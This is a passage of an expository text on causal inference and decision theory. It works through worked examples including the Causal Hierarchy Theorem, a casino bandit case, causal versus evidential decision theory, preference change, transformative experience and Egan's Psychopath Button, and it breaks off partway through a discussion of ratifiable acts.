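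The general result is the *Causal Hierarchy Theorem*. For any causal model, another model exists that would generate the same passive data but differs in the effects of some intervention. Similarly, interventional data almost always fail to determine the answers to some counterfactual questions. Here, "almost always" means that if one drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. One exception is a model in which a coin flip determines one variable and a second variable copies the first.

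Patterns of statistical independence are of limited help in identifying causes. Suppose three variables form a chain in which X influences Z and Z influences Y. Then X and Y are independent once one knows Z, but the same holds if the chain runs from Y to Z to X. Suppose also that each variable is 0 or 1, and that each variable after the first copies the previous one with an error rate of 0.1. The two chains generate the same data under passive observation, but setting X to 1 makes the probability that Y is 1 equal to 0.82 in the first chain and leaves it at 0.5 in the second.

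Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues warn that the theorem does not show that causal inference is impossible. Much of the field studies which causal conclusions follow from passive data combined with assumptions about the underlying mechanisms, as in the adjustment formula. Fairly mild general assumptions are sometimes enough to recover part of the causal graph. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise say in *Causal Inference* that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), researchers defend such assumptions either by appealing to background knowledge or by arguing that they exclude only a negligible part of the possibilities.

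A causal decision theorist cannot get the credences she needs from a record of outcomes alone, but she can still act. She starts with some credences about mechanisms, then uses the record to shift her credences among hypotheses that predict different records.

The same theorists also describe a case in which the naive reading gets the direction of an effect wrong. The survival rate was 43 percentage points higher among patients who received a certain drug than among those who didn't, because doctors had been good at picking out the patients it would help. But if everyone received the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. A health official who gave everyone the drug because of this record would cause many deaths.

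### What a randomized trial can miss

Randomization corrects for unrecorded common causes by overriding people's own inclinations, but those inclinations may be evidence about how a treatment would affect them. In the second explanation of the treatment record, the treatment helps only patients who would not have chosen it themselves. If that explanation is right, a patient inclined to refuse the treatment has more reason to accept it than she would have from the trial's average result alone.

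Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl construct a case about a casino to make this point. The casino has two slot machines and has discovered that gamblers' choices between them depend on whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The gamblers don't know this. The machines detect drunkenness and adjust their payout rates accordingly. The four possible situations are equally likely, and the chances of winning are as follows:

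| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine the gambler is drawn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sober, blinking | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Drunk, not blinking | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Drunk, blinking | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |

When gamblers play the machine they are drawn to, they win with probability 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 or 0.20, an average of 0.15. The law requires a payout rate of at least 0.30. To check compliance, state inspectors pay randomly selected gamblers to play randomly selected machines. In these tests, each machine pays out (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30 of the time, so the casino passes.

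An agent who sees only the inspectors' results has no reason to prefer either machine. Watching the other gamblers doesn't help, because both machines pay them 0.15. A gambler can do better than 0.30 by noticing which machine she is drawn to and playing the other one. If she is drawn to Machine 1, she is equally likely to be sober with no machine blinking or drunk with one blinking, so her chance of winning on Machine 2 is (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. If she is drawn to Machine 2, her chance on Machine 1 is also 0.45.

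She can even work this out without seeing the payout table, provided she has both sets of results. Half of gamblers are drawn to Machine 1, and they win 0.15 of the time on it. The rest win on it at some unknown rate x. Since the randomized rate for Machine 1 is 0.30,

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × x

and x is 0.45. With more than two machines this shortcut is not generally available. The agent can instead stop just before each play, note what she was about to do, and then randomize, keeping separate results for each inclination.

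Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested the idea in a simulated *bandit problem*, in which a player repeatedly chooses between machines with unknown payout rates. They compared three versions of Thompson sampling, a standard method that plays each machine about as often as it seems likely to be the best. They ran 1,000 rounds of 1,000 plays each and measured *regret*, which is how much less a player could expect to win than one who could see the hidden conditions. The ordinary version, which ignored inclinations, had an average regret of about 150 per round, as expected from winning 30% of the time instead of 45% over 1,000 plays. A version that kept separate results for each inclination had a regret of about 11, and one that also began with the observed results of ordinary gamblers had a regret of about 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also explains that the ordinary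 method cannot use the information in the player's inclination, so its losses keep growing in proportion to the number of plays.

In a second simulation, the observational and randomized evidence favor different machines. Ordinary gamblers win 0.40 of the time on Machine 1 and 0.15 on Machine 2, whereas randomized players win 0.35 of the time on Machine 1 and 0.375 on Machine 2. The best policy, which neither ranking gives, is again for a gambler to always switch from the machine she is drawn to. A gambler drawn to Machine 1 would win 0.60 of the time on Machine 2, and one drawn to Machine 2 would win 0.30 of the time on Machine 1.

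Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl present their rule as a replacement for maximizing the average result of an intervention. The rule is consistent with causal decision theory, which does not require the agent to ignore evidence about herself. Before the gambler notices her inclination, she has a credence of 0.25 in each of the four situations, and each machine scores 0.30 on the causal formula. Noticing that she is drawn to Machine 1 raises her credence in two of the situations to 0.5 each and rules out the other two. With these new credences, Machine 2 scores higher. Her inclination is evidence about states she cannot influence, and she conditionalizes on it before comparing her acts, without conditioning on the act she is evaluating.

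This requires her to notice the inclination while she can still act against it, and to distinguish it from her later intention to switch, which the payout table does not depend on. Dawid makes a similar distinction in medicine between the treatment someone intends and the treatment applied.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) states in a corollary that the best ordinary intervention can never outperform the best act that may depend on the agent's inclination, since she can also disregard that inclination. This result compares only the best available policies. An agent who is still learning has to divide her experience among more cases when she takes her inclinations into account, and she gains nothing from doing so if they turn out to carry no information.

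### Learning about causes by acting

In *Playing against Nature*, Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018) built a simple agent that both uses and improves its causal beliefs. They describe a doctor who sees a series of patients. Each has disease A or B, and the doctor doesn't know which. She can prescribe a pill or surgery. Each treatment works well for only one of the diseases, and the more effective treatment is riskier. Whether the patient lives depends on the disease, the treatment and whether its side effects are fatal.

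The agent knows this causal structure but not the probabilities. For each probability it needs, it keeps a set of counts, which begin at arbitrary values. With starting counts of one survival and one death, for example, it would estimate the chance of survival at 1/2. After three more survivals and one more death, the estimate would be 4/6. At each round the agent treats its current estimates as the truth and works out how likely the patient would be to live under each treatment:

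P(lives | do(treatment)) = sum over d and r of P(d) × P(r | treatment) × P(lives | d, treatment, r)

Here d is the disease and r is the reaction to the treatment. The agent chooses the treatment with the higher figure, observes what happens, and updates its counts.

In each round, the agent chooses a treatment using only forecasts. It observes the result afterwards, which matters only for later patients. The first patient's treatment depends entirely on the arbitrary starting counts, so the agent can follow the rule from the beginning but has no reason to expect good results until it has learned something.

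The researchers compared the causal agent with one that chose at random and one that used *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each act is and has no causal model. Over 20 rounds, Q-learning did better, and the causal agent did about as well as random choice until round 11. Over 50 rounds, the causal agent stayed close to Q-learning. Over 100 rounds it was slightly ahead, and over 200 the two were about equal.

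In a problem this small, a method that only tracks rewards can find the better treatment just as well, so these results do not show that causal beliefs improve an agent's choices. The researchers instead claim that the causal agent gains a model it can use to explain its choices and answer questions about treatments it did not give. Such a model could also be useful if the problem changed. If disease B became more common, for instance, the causal agent could revise P(d) and keep everything else it had learned, whereas an estimate of each treatment's reward would be out of date.

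The experiment was also a weak test of learning from noisy results, because the researchers assumed that the agent learned at the end of each round which disease the patient had, and their program returned the most likely outcome of the chosen treatment. They left for later work the case in which the agent does not know the causal structure. In *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems* (2018), they conjectured that the agent's rewards would eventually stay close to those of a method known to find the best act, but did not prove it.

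### Whether causal beliefs do any work

Some philosophers doubt that the agent needs causal beliefs. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, argues against the common view that choosing well requires causal knowledge. On his view, an agent should judge an option by what it is evidence for. If she knows how probable each outcome is given each act, and how much she values each outcome, her beliefs about what causes what make no further difference to what she should choose.

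An evidential decision theorist can defend this against the remedy example, in which recovery is more probable given that a patient took the remedy. She can reply that 0.68 is the recovery rate for a patient about whom one knows nothing else, and that the agent usually knows more. If the agent knows that her case is mild, her probability of recovering is 0.8 whether or not she takes the remedy. If she knows that it is severe, the probability is 0.2 either way. Even if she doesn't know how ill she is, she may know that she is choosing by calculating expected utilities, unlike the patients in the record, so her choice is not evidence of how ill she is. In all these cases, the evidential rule also advises her not to take a useless remedy.

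Huw Price takes a more conciliatory position in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), which starts from Lewis's account of chance. Lewis thought that nothing deserves to be called chance unless knowledge of it could constrain rational credence. For example, someone who knows only that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should have a credence of 0.5 that it will. Price proposes treating causation the same way. He thinks part of what makes something causation is that beliefs about it constrain how probable an agent should find an outcome given her act. On this view, causal and evidential decision theory are the objective and subjective faces of "the same practical coin", as chance and credence are.

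On this proposal, causal beliefs have some use, but they could not ultimately support an act that the agent's properly formed conditional credences count against. Newcomb's problem becomes a case in which causation is strange, rather than one in which an act is evidence for something it does not cause. Price recommends taking one box in the most supernatural versions, partly because of his views on agents with foreknowledge, but he sides with the causal theorists in more realistic cases.

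Causal decision theorists have two main replies. One is that causal beliefs help the agent form her conditional credences. The severity and fever records contain the same numbers, but the agent should expect the remedy to help her in one case and not in the other. To know which patients resemble her in the relevant way, she has to know whether the third variable was settled before they chose the remedy or was one of its effects. An evidential theorist can accept that this information matters but deny that it is irreducibly causal, since it may amount to facts about timing and judgments about which groups the agent is exchangeable with. The causal theorist will then ask what justifies those judgments, if not beliefs about what influences what. This reply is strong as a point about how people learn, since both sides need the agent to distinguish the two cases, but it does not show that the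 decision rule itself must refer to causes.

The other reply concerns cases in which both sides agree on all the probabilities. Yudkowsky's example is a parasitic infection, toxoplasmosis, that makes people enjoy petting cats. In one version, 20% of people who pet a kitten are infected, compared with 10% of those who don't, and the kitten is certified free of the parasite. Avoiding the kitten would be evidence against being infected but would not prevent infection, so the causal theorist pets the kitten. Here too, an evidential theorist can say that once someone notices how much she wants to pet the kitten, petting it gives her no further evidence of infection.

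That answer is not available in Newcomb's problem if the agent's choice is still evidence about the box after she has taken account of everything she knows about herself. Price anticipates the objection that he has only changed the meaning of "cause", and that relabelling cannot make an irrational act rational. A causal theorist could give up the word and ask whether the box would have held anything different if she had chosen otherwise. If the answer is no, she will still want the extra thousand. Dawid's account does not settle the matter, because he assumes that the forecast for an outcome if someone *were* to act is the same as the forecast after learning only that she has acted. This assumption causes no trouble for headaches, but it is the point in dispute in Newcomb's problem. Lewis thought the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

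## What an observation changes and what it leaves fixed

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to rank acts, but they agree that an agent should learn from how her earlier acts turned out. Suppose the patient in the drug example takes the drug and it fails. A year later she catches a similar illness and must decide whether to take the drug again. She believes being a responder is a lasting trait, so the failed dose is evidence about what another dose would do.

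### The drug example after a failed dose

Her credence that she was a responder was 0.5. Responders who take the drug have a 0.1 chance of not recovering, and everyone else has a 0.7 chance. Bayes's theorem, which spells out the conditional credence that conditionalization requires, gives

Cr(responder | dose failed) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125

Taking the drug scores 15 + 60q, where q is her credence that she is a responder, and abstaining scores 30.

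| | Credence that she is a responder | Take the drug | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first dose | 0.5 | 45 | 30 |
| After a failed dose | 0.125 | 22.5 | 30 |
| After a successful dose | 0.75 | 60 | 30 |

She should therefore abstain this time, but a patient who began with a credence above 0.7 should take the drug again after one failure. A failure divides the odds that someone is a responder by seven, and taking the drug remains the better choice as long as q is above 0.25.

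The patient's choice has reversed, but the utilities of her fully described outcomes have not changed. Recovering without side effects is still worth 100, recovering with them 85, having them without recovering −15, and having neither 0. Her beliefs about how each kind of patient responds are also the same, so the cells of her original table are still 75, 15, 30 and 30. The failed dose changed only the weights she gives to the two columns. She still uses the same decision rule.

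### Wanting the drug and wanting to recover

The patient might say that she no longer wants the drug. This is a natural thing to say, and it is true of desirability, Jeffrey's measure of how much an agent values a proposition. Let W range over the fully described outcomes in which X is true. Then

desirability of X = sum over W of Cr(W | X) × u(W)

The desirability of "I take the drug for this illness" fell from 45 before the first dose to 22.5 after it. The utilities of the outcomes are the same, but she now thinks the good outcomes are less likely. Desirability equals causal expected utility here because her choice is not evidence about which kind of patient she is.

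Most everyday wants can change when someone learns more about how to get what she already wanted. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli describe someone who wants to write a philosophy book that fills a gap in the literature. When she learns that there are few introductions to preference change, she comes to want to write one, but her underlying aim stays the same. They distinguish this from a change in *fundamental* preferences, where what someone wants changes without her having learned anything about how to get what she already wanted.

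If utilities stay fixed and the agent conditionalizes on E, her new desirability for any proposition X is simply her old desirability for X and E together:

new desirability of X = sum over W of Cr(W | X and E) × u(W) = old desirability of (X and E)

Before her first dose, the patient could have worked out that, after a failure, taking the drug for a later illness would be worth 22.5. Philosophers have discussed rules for revising values under the name *utility conditionalization*. *Replacing Diachronic Principles* (2015), a book chapter, treats it alongside ordinary conditionalization as a principle about how attitudes should change over time, and seeks a replacement for both. Michael Nielsen's paper *Preference Change and Utility Conditionalization* (2022) also discusses it.

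The equation above cannot show that utilities stay fixed, because its derivation uses the same u before and after the observation. If the patient's utilities had changed, her new desirabilities would not match her old conditional desirabilities, even if she had revised her credences perfectly.

### When the observation is uncertain

Conditionalization applies when the agent becomes certain of something. But suppose the patient was feverish during her first illness and remembers that week badly. She thinks the drug probably failed, but she isn't sure. Jeffrey generalized conditionalization for cases like this. If experience shifts her credence in E without making her certain of it, then

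new Cr(H) = new Cr(E) × old Cr(H | E) + new Cr(not E) × old Cr(H | not E)

She averages the credence she would have if she were certain of E and the credence she would have if she were certain of its opposite, weighting each by how likely she now thinks that case is. If her credence that the dose failed is now 0.8, her credence that she is a responder should be 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.25. Taking the drug and abstaining then both score 30, so she should abstain if she is any surer that the dose failed and take the drug if she is any less sure. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which her new credence in E is 1.

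Jeffrey's rule is correct only if the experience affects her other beliefs only through E. It would give the wrong answer if she also dimly remembered a rash that is common among non-responders, since the rash is evidence about her kind whether or not the dose failed. She could then apply the rule to a finer set of possibilities that also specify whether there was a rash. The rule can be used to calculate her other credences once her credence in the failure is set at 0.8, but it doesn't explain why that credence should be 0.8.

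### Three explanations of one reversal

The economist Gary Becker proposed a general framework for explaining behavior, in which everyone has the same fixed tastes and maximizes expected utility. Richard Bradley examined this thesis in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) and distinguished three models by what each allows to vary.

In the *classical conditioning* model, preferences change only because the agent gets new information. Her fundamental beliefs and desires stay the same. The *Jeffrey conditioning* model also allows her prior beliefs to change, but not her fundamental desires. *Generalized conditioning* allows her information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires all to change.

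The patient could stop taking the drug for any of three reasons. She might have seen a dose fail. She might have seen nothing new but decided on reflection that she had been too confident that she was a responder, and lowered her credence from 0.5 to 0.2. Or she might have kept her credence at 0.5 but come to mind the side effects more, so that they now count for −35 instead of −15.

| What changed | Credence that she is a responder | Value of side effects | Take the drug | Abstain |
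|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.125 | −15 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Prior beliefs | 0.2 | −15 | 27 | 30 |
| Desires | 0.5 | −35 | 25 | 30 |

Someone who saw only that she had stopped taking the drug could not tell whether her desires, her prior beliefs or her information had changed. It would help to see how much she would give up for a second pill that removes the side effects but has no bearing on recovery. With this pill, taking the drug would score 30 + 60q and abstaining would score 30, so each patient would give up at most 60q for it. That is 30 units of value for the patient whose desires changed, 12 for the one whose prior beliefs changed and 7.5 for the one with new information. The last two amounts differ only because the two patients' credences differ, so to tell new information from reconsideration, one would still have to ask what each patient had learned.

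Becker's approach can often explain an apparent change of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have tried to combine preferences over goods with "household production functions", which describe what people make from the goods they buy. For example, the patient may always have cared equally about comfort, but the same drug makes her more uncomfortable as she gets older. That would be a good explanation if separate evidence showed that the drug now affects her differently. Without such evidence, one could explain any behavior by inventing a constant taste and a suitable change in what satisfies it, and the thesis would only be a way of describing people.

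Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, call the standard picture elegant and parsimonious but think it leaves out preference changes that come from experience or from psychological shifts other than learning. They represent each alternative as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. Her preferences can change because different dimensions come to matter. For example, the patient may always have known that the manufacturer tests the drug on animals, but this might start to affect her choices only after she gets a dog, even though she has learned nothing new about the drug.

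Changing one preference usually requires changing others to keep the whole set consistent. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Lane, who prefers Bowie to Britney and Britney to the Bee Gees, and therefore Bowie to the Bee Gees. If she comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie, she must also revise at least one of the other two preferences, but consistency alone doesn't determine which. Strohmaier and Messerli also point out that someone may start with no preference. For example, a person browsing a streaming service may settle on a ranking of the films without learning anything about them or reversing an earlier preference.

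In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) criticizes Bradley's Bayesian account of how a change in some preferences should spread to the rest. He compares it with a rival model by Sven Ove Hansson, which is based on the logic of belief revision. Among other complaints, he thinks Bradley's model is unrealistic and neglects an important way in which preferences change.

### Why learning usually changes credences

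In *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, Vassend (2021) asks why an agent who gets new evidence should adjust her credences instead of her utilities. He argues that nothing in the formal theory prevents her from adjusting her utilities instead, and that there are good arguments for updating utilities as well as credences. He concludes that nothing justifies updating only credences in the light of evidence, though he thinks this raises a further puzzle.

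The formula itself rules out little. In the drug example, the patient could leave her credence at 0.5 after the failed dose and rescale her values instead. Her credence that she is a responder should have fallen from 0.5 to 0.125, so she multiplies every value in the responder column by 0.25. Her credence that she is not a responder should have risen from 0.5 to 0.875, so she multiplies every value in the other column by 1.75.

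- take the drug: 0.5 × (0.25 × 75) + 0.5 × (1.75 × 15) = 22.5
- abstain: 0.5 × (0.25 × 30) + 0.5 × (1.75 × 30) = 30

She gets the same scores as before and makes the same choice. The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives a more tempting example. Someone whose startup has a 10% chance of earning $9 billion might be more comfortable believing that it has a 90% chance of earning $1 billion. The expected profit is $900 million either way.

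The post also explains why such substitutions don't always work in practice. An agent's probabilities for different things depend on each other, evidence no longer works in the usual way, and no known method for learning the right combination is better than getting the probabilities and utilities right separately.

If the patient kept her credence at 0.5 after one failed dose, she would expect a second dose to work with probability 0.6. The correct probability is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.375, so she would give her sister the wrong answer if asked how likely the drug was to work. She would also have to value recovery without side effects at 25 if she is a responder and 175 if she isn't, although she cares which kind of patient she is only as a means to recovery.

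These are good reasons for her to keep her forecasts separate from her values. She can more easily collect evidence about what her acts would cause if her credences represent how likely she thinks things are. But these reasons show only that she shouldn't use her utilities to store information about the drug, not that her utilities never change or never should.

### Outcomes one cannot value in advance

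So far the patient has known how much each outcome is worth to her. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often don't know this. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what it is like and they could only have learned this by having it.

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Richard Pettigrew illustrates her argument with a bet. If a coin lands heads, the bettor gets toast with Vegemite, a spread she has never tasted. If it lands tails, she loses £1. She knows how likely heads is and how much she would mind losing £1. But the value of the toast depends largely on what Vegemite tastes like to her, which she can't know until she tries it. She is therefore missing one of the utilities in the calculation, and it seems she can't work out whether to accept the bet.

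Many decision theorists would not be troubled by this. They think credences and utilities merely summarize an agent's preferences among acts, and that rationality requires only that those preferences be consistent. Someone who turns down the bet may be consistent. Paul's argument is about people who want to use the theory to decide what to do, or to justify what they have done, and who therefore need access to their own utilities. She makes an exception for someone with a strong desire for a new experience, who can choose the Vegemite for that reason without knowing whether she will like it.

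The usual reply treats the missing utility as one more fact about which the agent is uncertain. Pettigrew divides each state of the world into several, according to what the agent's utility function might be. One state might be "the coin lands heads and I value the toast at 10", and another "the coin lands heads and I value the toast at −50". Each of these states specifies how much the outcome is worth, so the agent needs only credences over them. Her expected utility for an act A is then

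expected utility of A = sum over u of u × Cr(my utility for A is u)

In a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, Pettigrew compares the Vegemite case with a room in which a person will either receive £5 or have to hand over £5. Someone outside who doesn't know which will happen doesn't know what entering is worth. Nobody thinks this defeats decision theory, because she can assign credences to the two possibilities.

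The person outside the room can list the possible outcomes and knows what each would be like, but someone deciding whether to try Vegemite may be unable to list the possible tastes, because it might taste like nothing she has ever eaten. Pettigrew answers that she doesn't have to, because the formula above requires only a list of numbers. Suppose she knows that her utility for eating Vegemite is −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30, and considers these equally likely. The average is −18, so if abstaining is worth 0, she should not eat it.

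One objection to equal credences is that fifteen different tastes might be worth −50 to her and only one worth −100, in which case −50 deserves more weight. Pettigrew accepts this but doesn't think the difficulty is specific to taste, since anyone with very little evidence faces it. If a handkerchief in someone's pocket is either red or blue, one might give red a credence of 1/2, but if one divides blue into light blue and dark blue, one might give red 1/3 instead.

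Usually she has some evidence, because other people have tried Vegemite and can say whether they liked it. Their reports may be unreliable. Paul notes that there is strong pressure in some societies to claim that one enjoys being a parent. An agent can allow for this in her calculation. Suppose 70% of parents in a survey say that parenthood is worth a great deal to them. If they are all truthful, someone who regards herself as a typical member of the group should have a credence of 0.7 that she would value it highly too. But suppose that everyone who values it highly says so, and that 40% of those who don't value it highly also say so. If h is the proportion who really do,

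0.7 = h + 0.4 × (1 − h)

and h is 0.5. The difference could affect her decision. Say that remaining childless is worth 0, parenthood is worth 50 to those who value it highly, and it is worth −100 to the others. At 0.7, becoming a parent scores 35 − 30 = 5. At 0.5, it scores 25 − 50 = −25.

She must also decide whether the people in the survey are enough like her. Dawid's aspirin-taker faced the same problem when she looked for a group with headaches like hers. The problem may be harder here because the people surveyed must resemble her in what they care about.

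Paul is not satisfied with this reply. She thinks we want to choose authentically, by assessing our preferences from our own point of view and then living with the results. Someone who decides whether to become a parent by looking up what other people reported seems to her alienated from the decision. Paul compares this with obeying a moral code one doesn't fully accept, or following a group with whom one shares few values.

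Pettigrew thinks the comparison fails. Someone who simply defers to a group uses the group's values in place of her own, whereas someone who consults a survey is trying to learn about her own values. She chooses what she expects to be best by those values, although she is uncertain what they are. If she learned that the respondents' values differed drastically from hers in every other part of life, she would stop relying on their answers, but someone who was merely deferring would have no reason to stop.

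His argument succeeds against the claim that such choices fall outside decision theory, because the agent can form a reasonable forecast of how she would value the experience. That forecast may still be inaccurate, and imagining the experience may do little to improve it. A small taste could help someone predict whether she will like Vegemite, but nobody can learn what parenthood would be like by trying it for an afternoon. The expected-utility formula doesn't address how much this matters to the authenticity of a choice, which depends on what makes a life one's own.

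### Discovering a value and acquiring a new one

Pettigrew's reply keeps the assumption that utilities are fixed. When someone tastes Vegemite and hates it, she learns which of the possible utility functions was hers. She gave a low value to "I eat Vegemite and my utility for it is −50" before the tasting, and she still gives it a low value afterward.

The same could be true of the drug's side effects. If the patient had never had them, −15 was only an estimate. Suppose she thought they were equally likely to be worth −5 or −25 to her. The average is −15, so her original calculation is unaffected. She takes the first dose, it fails, and she finds out how bad the side effects are. Her probability of recovering on another dose is now 0.375.

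- side effects worth −5: 0.375 × 100 − 5 = 32.5
- side effects worth −25: 0.375 × 100 − 25 = 12.5

Abstaining is worth 30, so if the side effects turned out to be mild, she should take the drug again even though it failed. She learned from the dose about her kind and about her own valuation, and she needs both to decide.

Another patient had taken similar drugs before and knew that the side effects were worth −15 to her. During her long illness she came to care more about having a clear head, and now they are worth −25. Her calculation for the next dose is the same as that of the patient who discovered that the side effects were bad, so the two will make the same choice. But the patient who made the discovery had misjudged the side effects, and better information beforehand would have corrected her. The patient whose values changed had made no mistake, because the side effects were worth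 −15 to her before her illness. No information about the drug or her own reactions would have shown otherwise at that time.

It may be hard to tell which of these has happened. A person who says "I never really liked parties" may have discovered something about herself, or she may be projecting her present tastes onto the past. Some philosophers would also draw the distinction differently. *Desire Expectation Invariance* discusses the thesis that rationality ties how much an agent desires something to her beliefs about how good it is. If that is right, forming a belief about what is good would be enough to produce the desire, and at least some apparent changes in value would be changes in belief about what is valuable. Not all of these changes would be responses to evidence, since people can change their minds about what is good without learning anything.

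### Choosing when one's values will change

Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes what someone values. A person who expects such a change has a problem even if she has no uncertainty. Pettigrew imagines someone deciding whether to adopt a child. She now values time with friends more than time with family, and she knows that adopting would mean less time with friends and more with family. She will come to prefer time with family if she adopts and go on preferring time with friends if she doesn't, so she will later approve of whichever choice she makes. Knowing everything about the consequences doesn't help her until she decides whose values should count.

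*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) collects other cases. Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values self-direction slightly less than conformity, and the conservation job suits her as she is. But she knows that police training would probably make her value conformity more, and that police work would then suit her slightly better than the conservation job suits her now. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel, and she will regret her choice either way. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and the finished book will fall short of them. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will know that the book would have met them.

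We can sometimes explain a predicted change without supposing that the person's basic values will be different. Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety, for £50 now. He would love the trip today but probably won't enjoy it then. One could say that Erik values enjoyment at every age, and that roller coasters will stop providing it. Fernando is harder to describe this way. He wants his pension scheme to give a tenth of his payments to charity after he retires, but he knows that by then he would rather leave the money to his children. He doesn't expect to learn anything about charities that would explain the difference.

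Pettigrew's proposal is to let all the person's values contribute. Her *local* utility function at a time measures how much she values a life at that time. The *global* utility she uses for making a decision is a weighted sum of the local ones. If an outcome consists of what she does and how the world is (A and S), together with her local utilities at times 1 to n, then

global utility of the outcome = sum over j of (weight for time j) × (local utility of A and S at time j)

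A simplified version of the adoption case has only two times, now and later. Suppose she now values a life with an adopted child at 2 and a life without one at 6. If she adopts, she will later value the life with the child at 9. If she doesn't, her values will stay the same. Let w be the weight of her present values and 1 − w the weight of her later ones.

- adopt: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w
- don't adopt: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

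She should adopt if and only if w is below 3/7. This assumes that a 9 on her later scale represents more value than a 6 on her present one. Pettigrew's book has a chapter on whether such comparisons between a person's different selves make sense.

A causal decision theorist can use this framework without changing how she forecasts. She can have credences about how adopting would affect the agent's values, just as she can about any other effect of the act. But she cannot get the weight w from any forecast.

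Pettigrew considers whether people should give more weight to selves whose values are closer to their present values. This would allow a left-wing voter to disregard the views of the right-wing person she might become, but it would also encourage people to be parochial about their current values. If someone decides not to adopt merely because her values as a parent would be far from her present ones, Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong. He doubts that asking which values she wants to have would help, because her answer would change with her values. At present she is glad to value friends above family, but as a parent she would be glad to value family above friends.

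In another blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew suggests that the answer depends on what is at stake. Someone who loves Disney water parks could pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a new one, but knows she will have lost interest by then. She should go by her future values and keep the money. Someone who expects to drift from liberal to illiberal opinions, and who can choose now what her country's immigration policy will be in twenty years, should go by her present values, because she thinks the later ones are mistaken. In a third case, a person must decide now whether to leave a city in twenty years for her dream job. Leaving would end a friendship that by then will matter more to her than the job. Pettigrew finds this case less clear and thinks both sets of values count, especially if she will hold the later ones for a long time.

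He explains this by distinguishing three ways people value things. A trip to a water park matters to someone only while she is on it. She values a friendship or a career throughout her life, including before it begins. Her views about immigration concern what is objectively good, and for those she can rely only on her present judgment. He therefore adds together her present assessment of objective value, her enduring personal values at each time from now on, and the momentary value of each experience when it happens. The proposal matches his judgments about the three cases, though he designed it to do so. Someone less confident in her present moral opinions might want her future views about immigration to count too.

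All of these theories allow for changes that the standard account of learning leaves out. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes its model of a rational agent as a family of models, which differ on questions such as whether to constrain how basic desires may change. When the patient works out what a failed dose implies for the next one, she can assume that her utilities will stay fixed, because this lets her attribute the whole change in her choice to what she learned about the drug. That assumption may well be accurate over a year of minor illnesses, but it would be a poor one for the person deciding whether to adopt. Conditionalization constrains only how credences respond to evidence, so a person can follow it perfectly while coming to care about different things.

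## When a choice or a prophecy is evidence about the outcome

The patient learned that her first dose had failed only after she took it, so the evidence could help only with her next decision. But an agent can also get evidence about what an act would cause while she is still choosing. Her own inclination can be such evidence, as it was for the gamblers in the casino. A trustworthy report from the future would be another example. Philosophers have used both kinds of evidence to argue that causal decision theory gives bad advice.

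### The Psychopath Button

*Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) describes Paul, who can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Paul would much rather live in a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live alongside them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Egan gives no figures, so suppose that getting rid of the psychopaths and surviving is worth 10 to Paul, dying −100, and leaving things as they are 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05. Pressing the button would not turn him into one, so he cannot influence whether he is one.

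- press: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5
- don't press: 0

Under causal decision theory, it therefore seems that he should press. But suppose he notices that he is leaning towards pressing, takes this as evidence that he is a psychopath, and raises his credence in that to 0.95. Pressing then scores 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.5. In general, if p is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing scores 10 − 110p. The two acts tie when p is 1/11, or about 0.09.

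Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational, and that causal decision theory recommends it because the theory uses Paul's initial credence of 0.05. He holds that someone with two options should not choose the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. He allows exceptions where an unlikely good outcome is good enough to justify the risk, but this isn't one of them.

Evidential decision theory does imply that Paul should not press, because it evaluates pressing using his credence *given that he presses*, which is 0.95. Egan still rejects the theory because it also implies, wrongly in his view, that someone who enjoys smoking should not smoke even when they know that smoking is only a symptom of a condition that causes cancer. He wished he had a third theory to offer.

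Paul's credences are consistent only if he thinks he is unlikely to press. If his credence that he is a psychopath is 95% given that he presses, but only 5% overall, his credence that he will press can be at most 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Pressing therefore scores 4.5 only while he is nearly sure that he won't press.

### Ratifiable acts

An act is *ratifiable* if it has the highest causal expected utility assuming the agent has irrevocably chosen it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable because, even after the agent has settled on it, it has a causal expected utility 1,000 higher than taking one box.

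Paul has no ratifiable act. Suppose that deciding not to press would lower his credence that he is a psychopath to 0.01.

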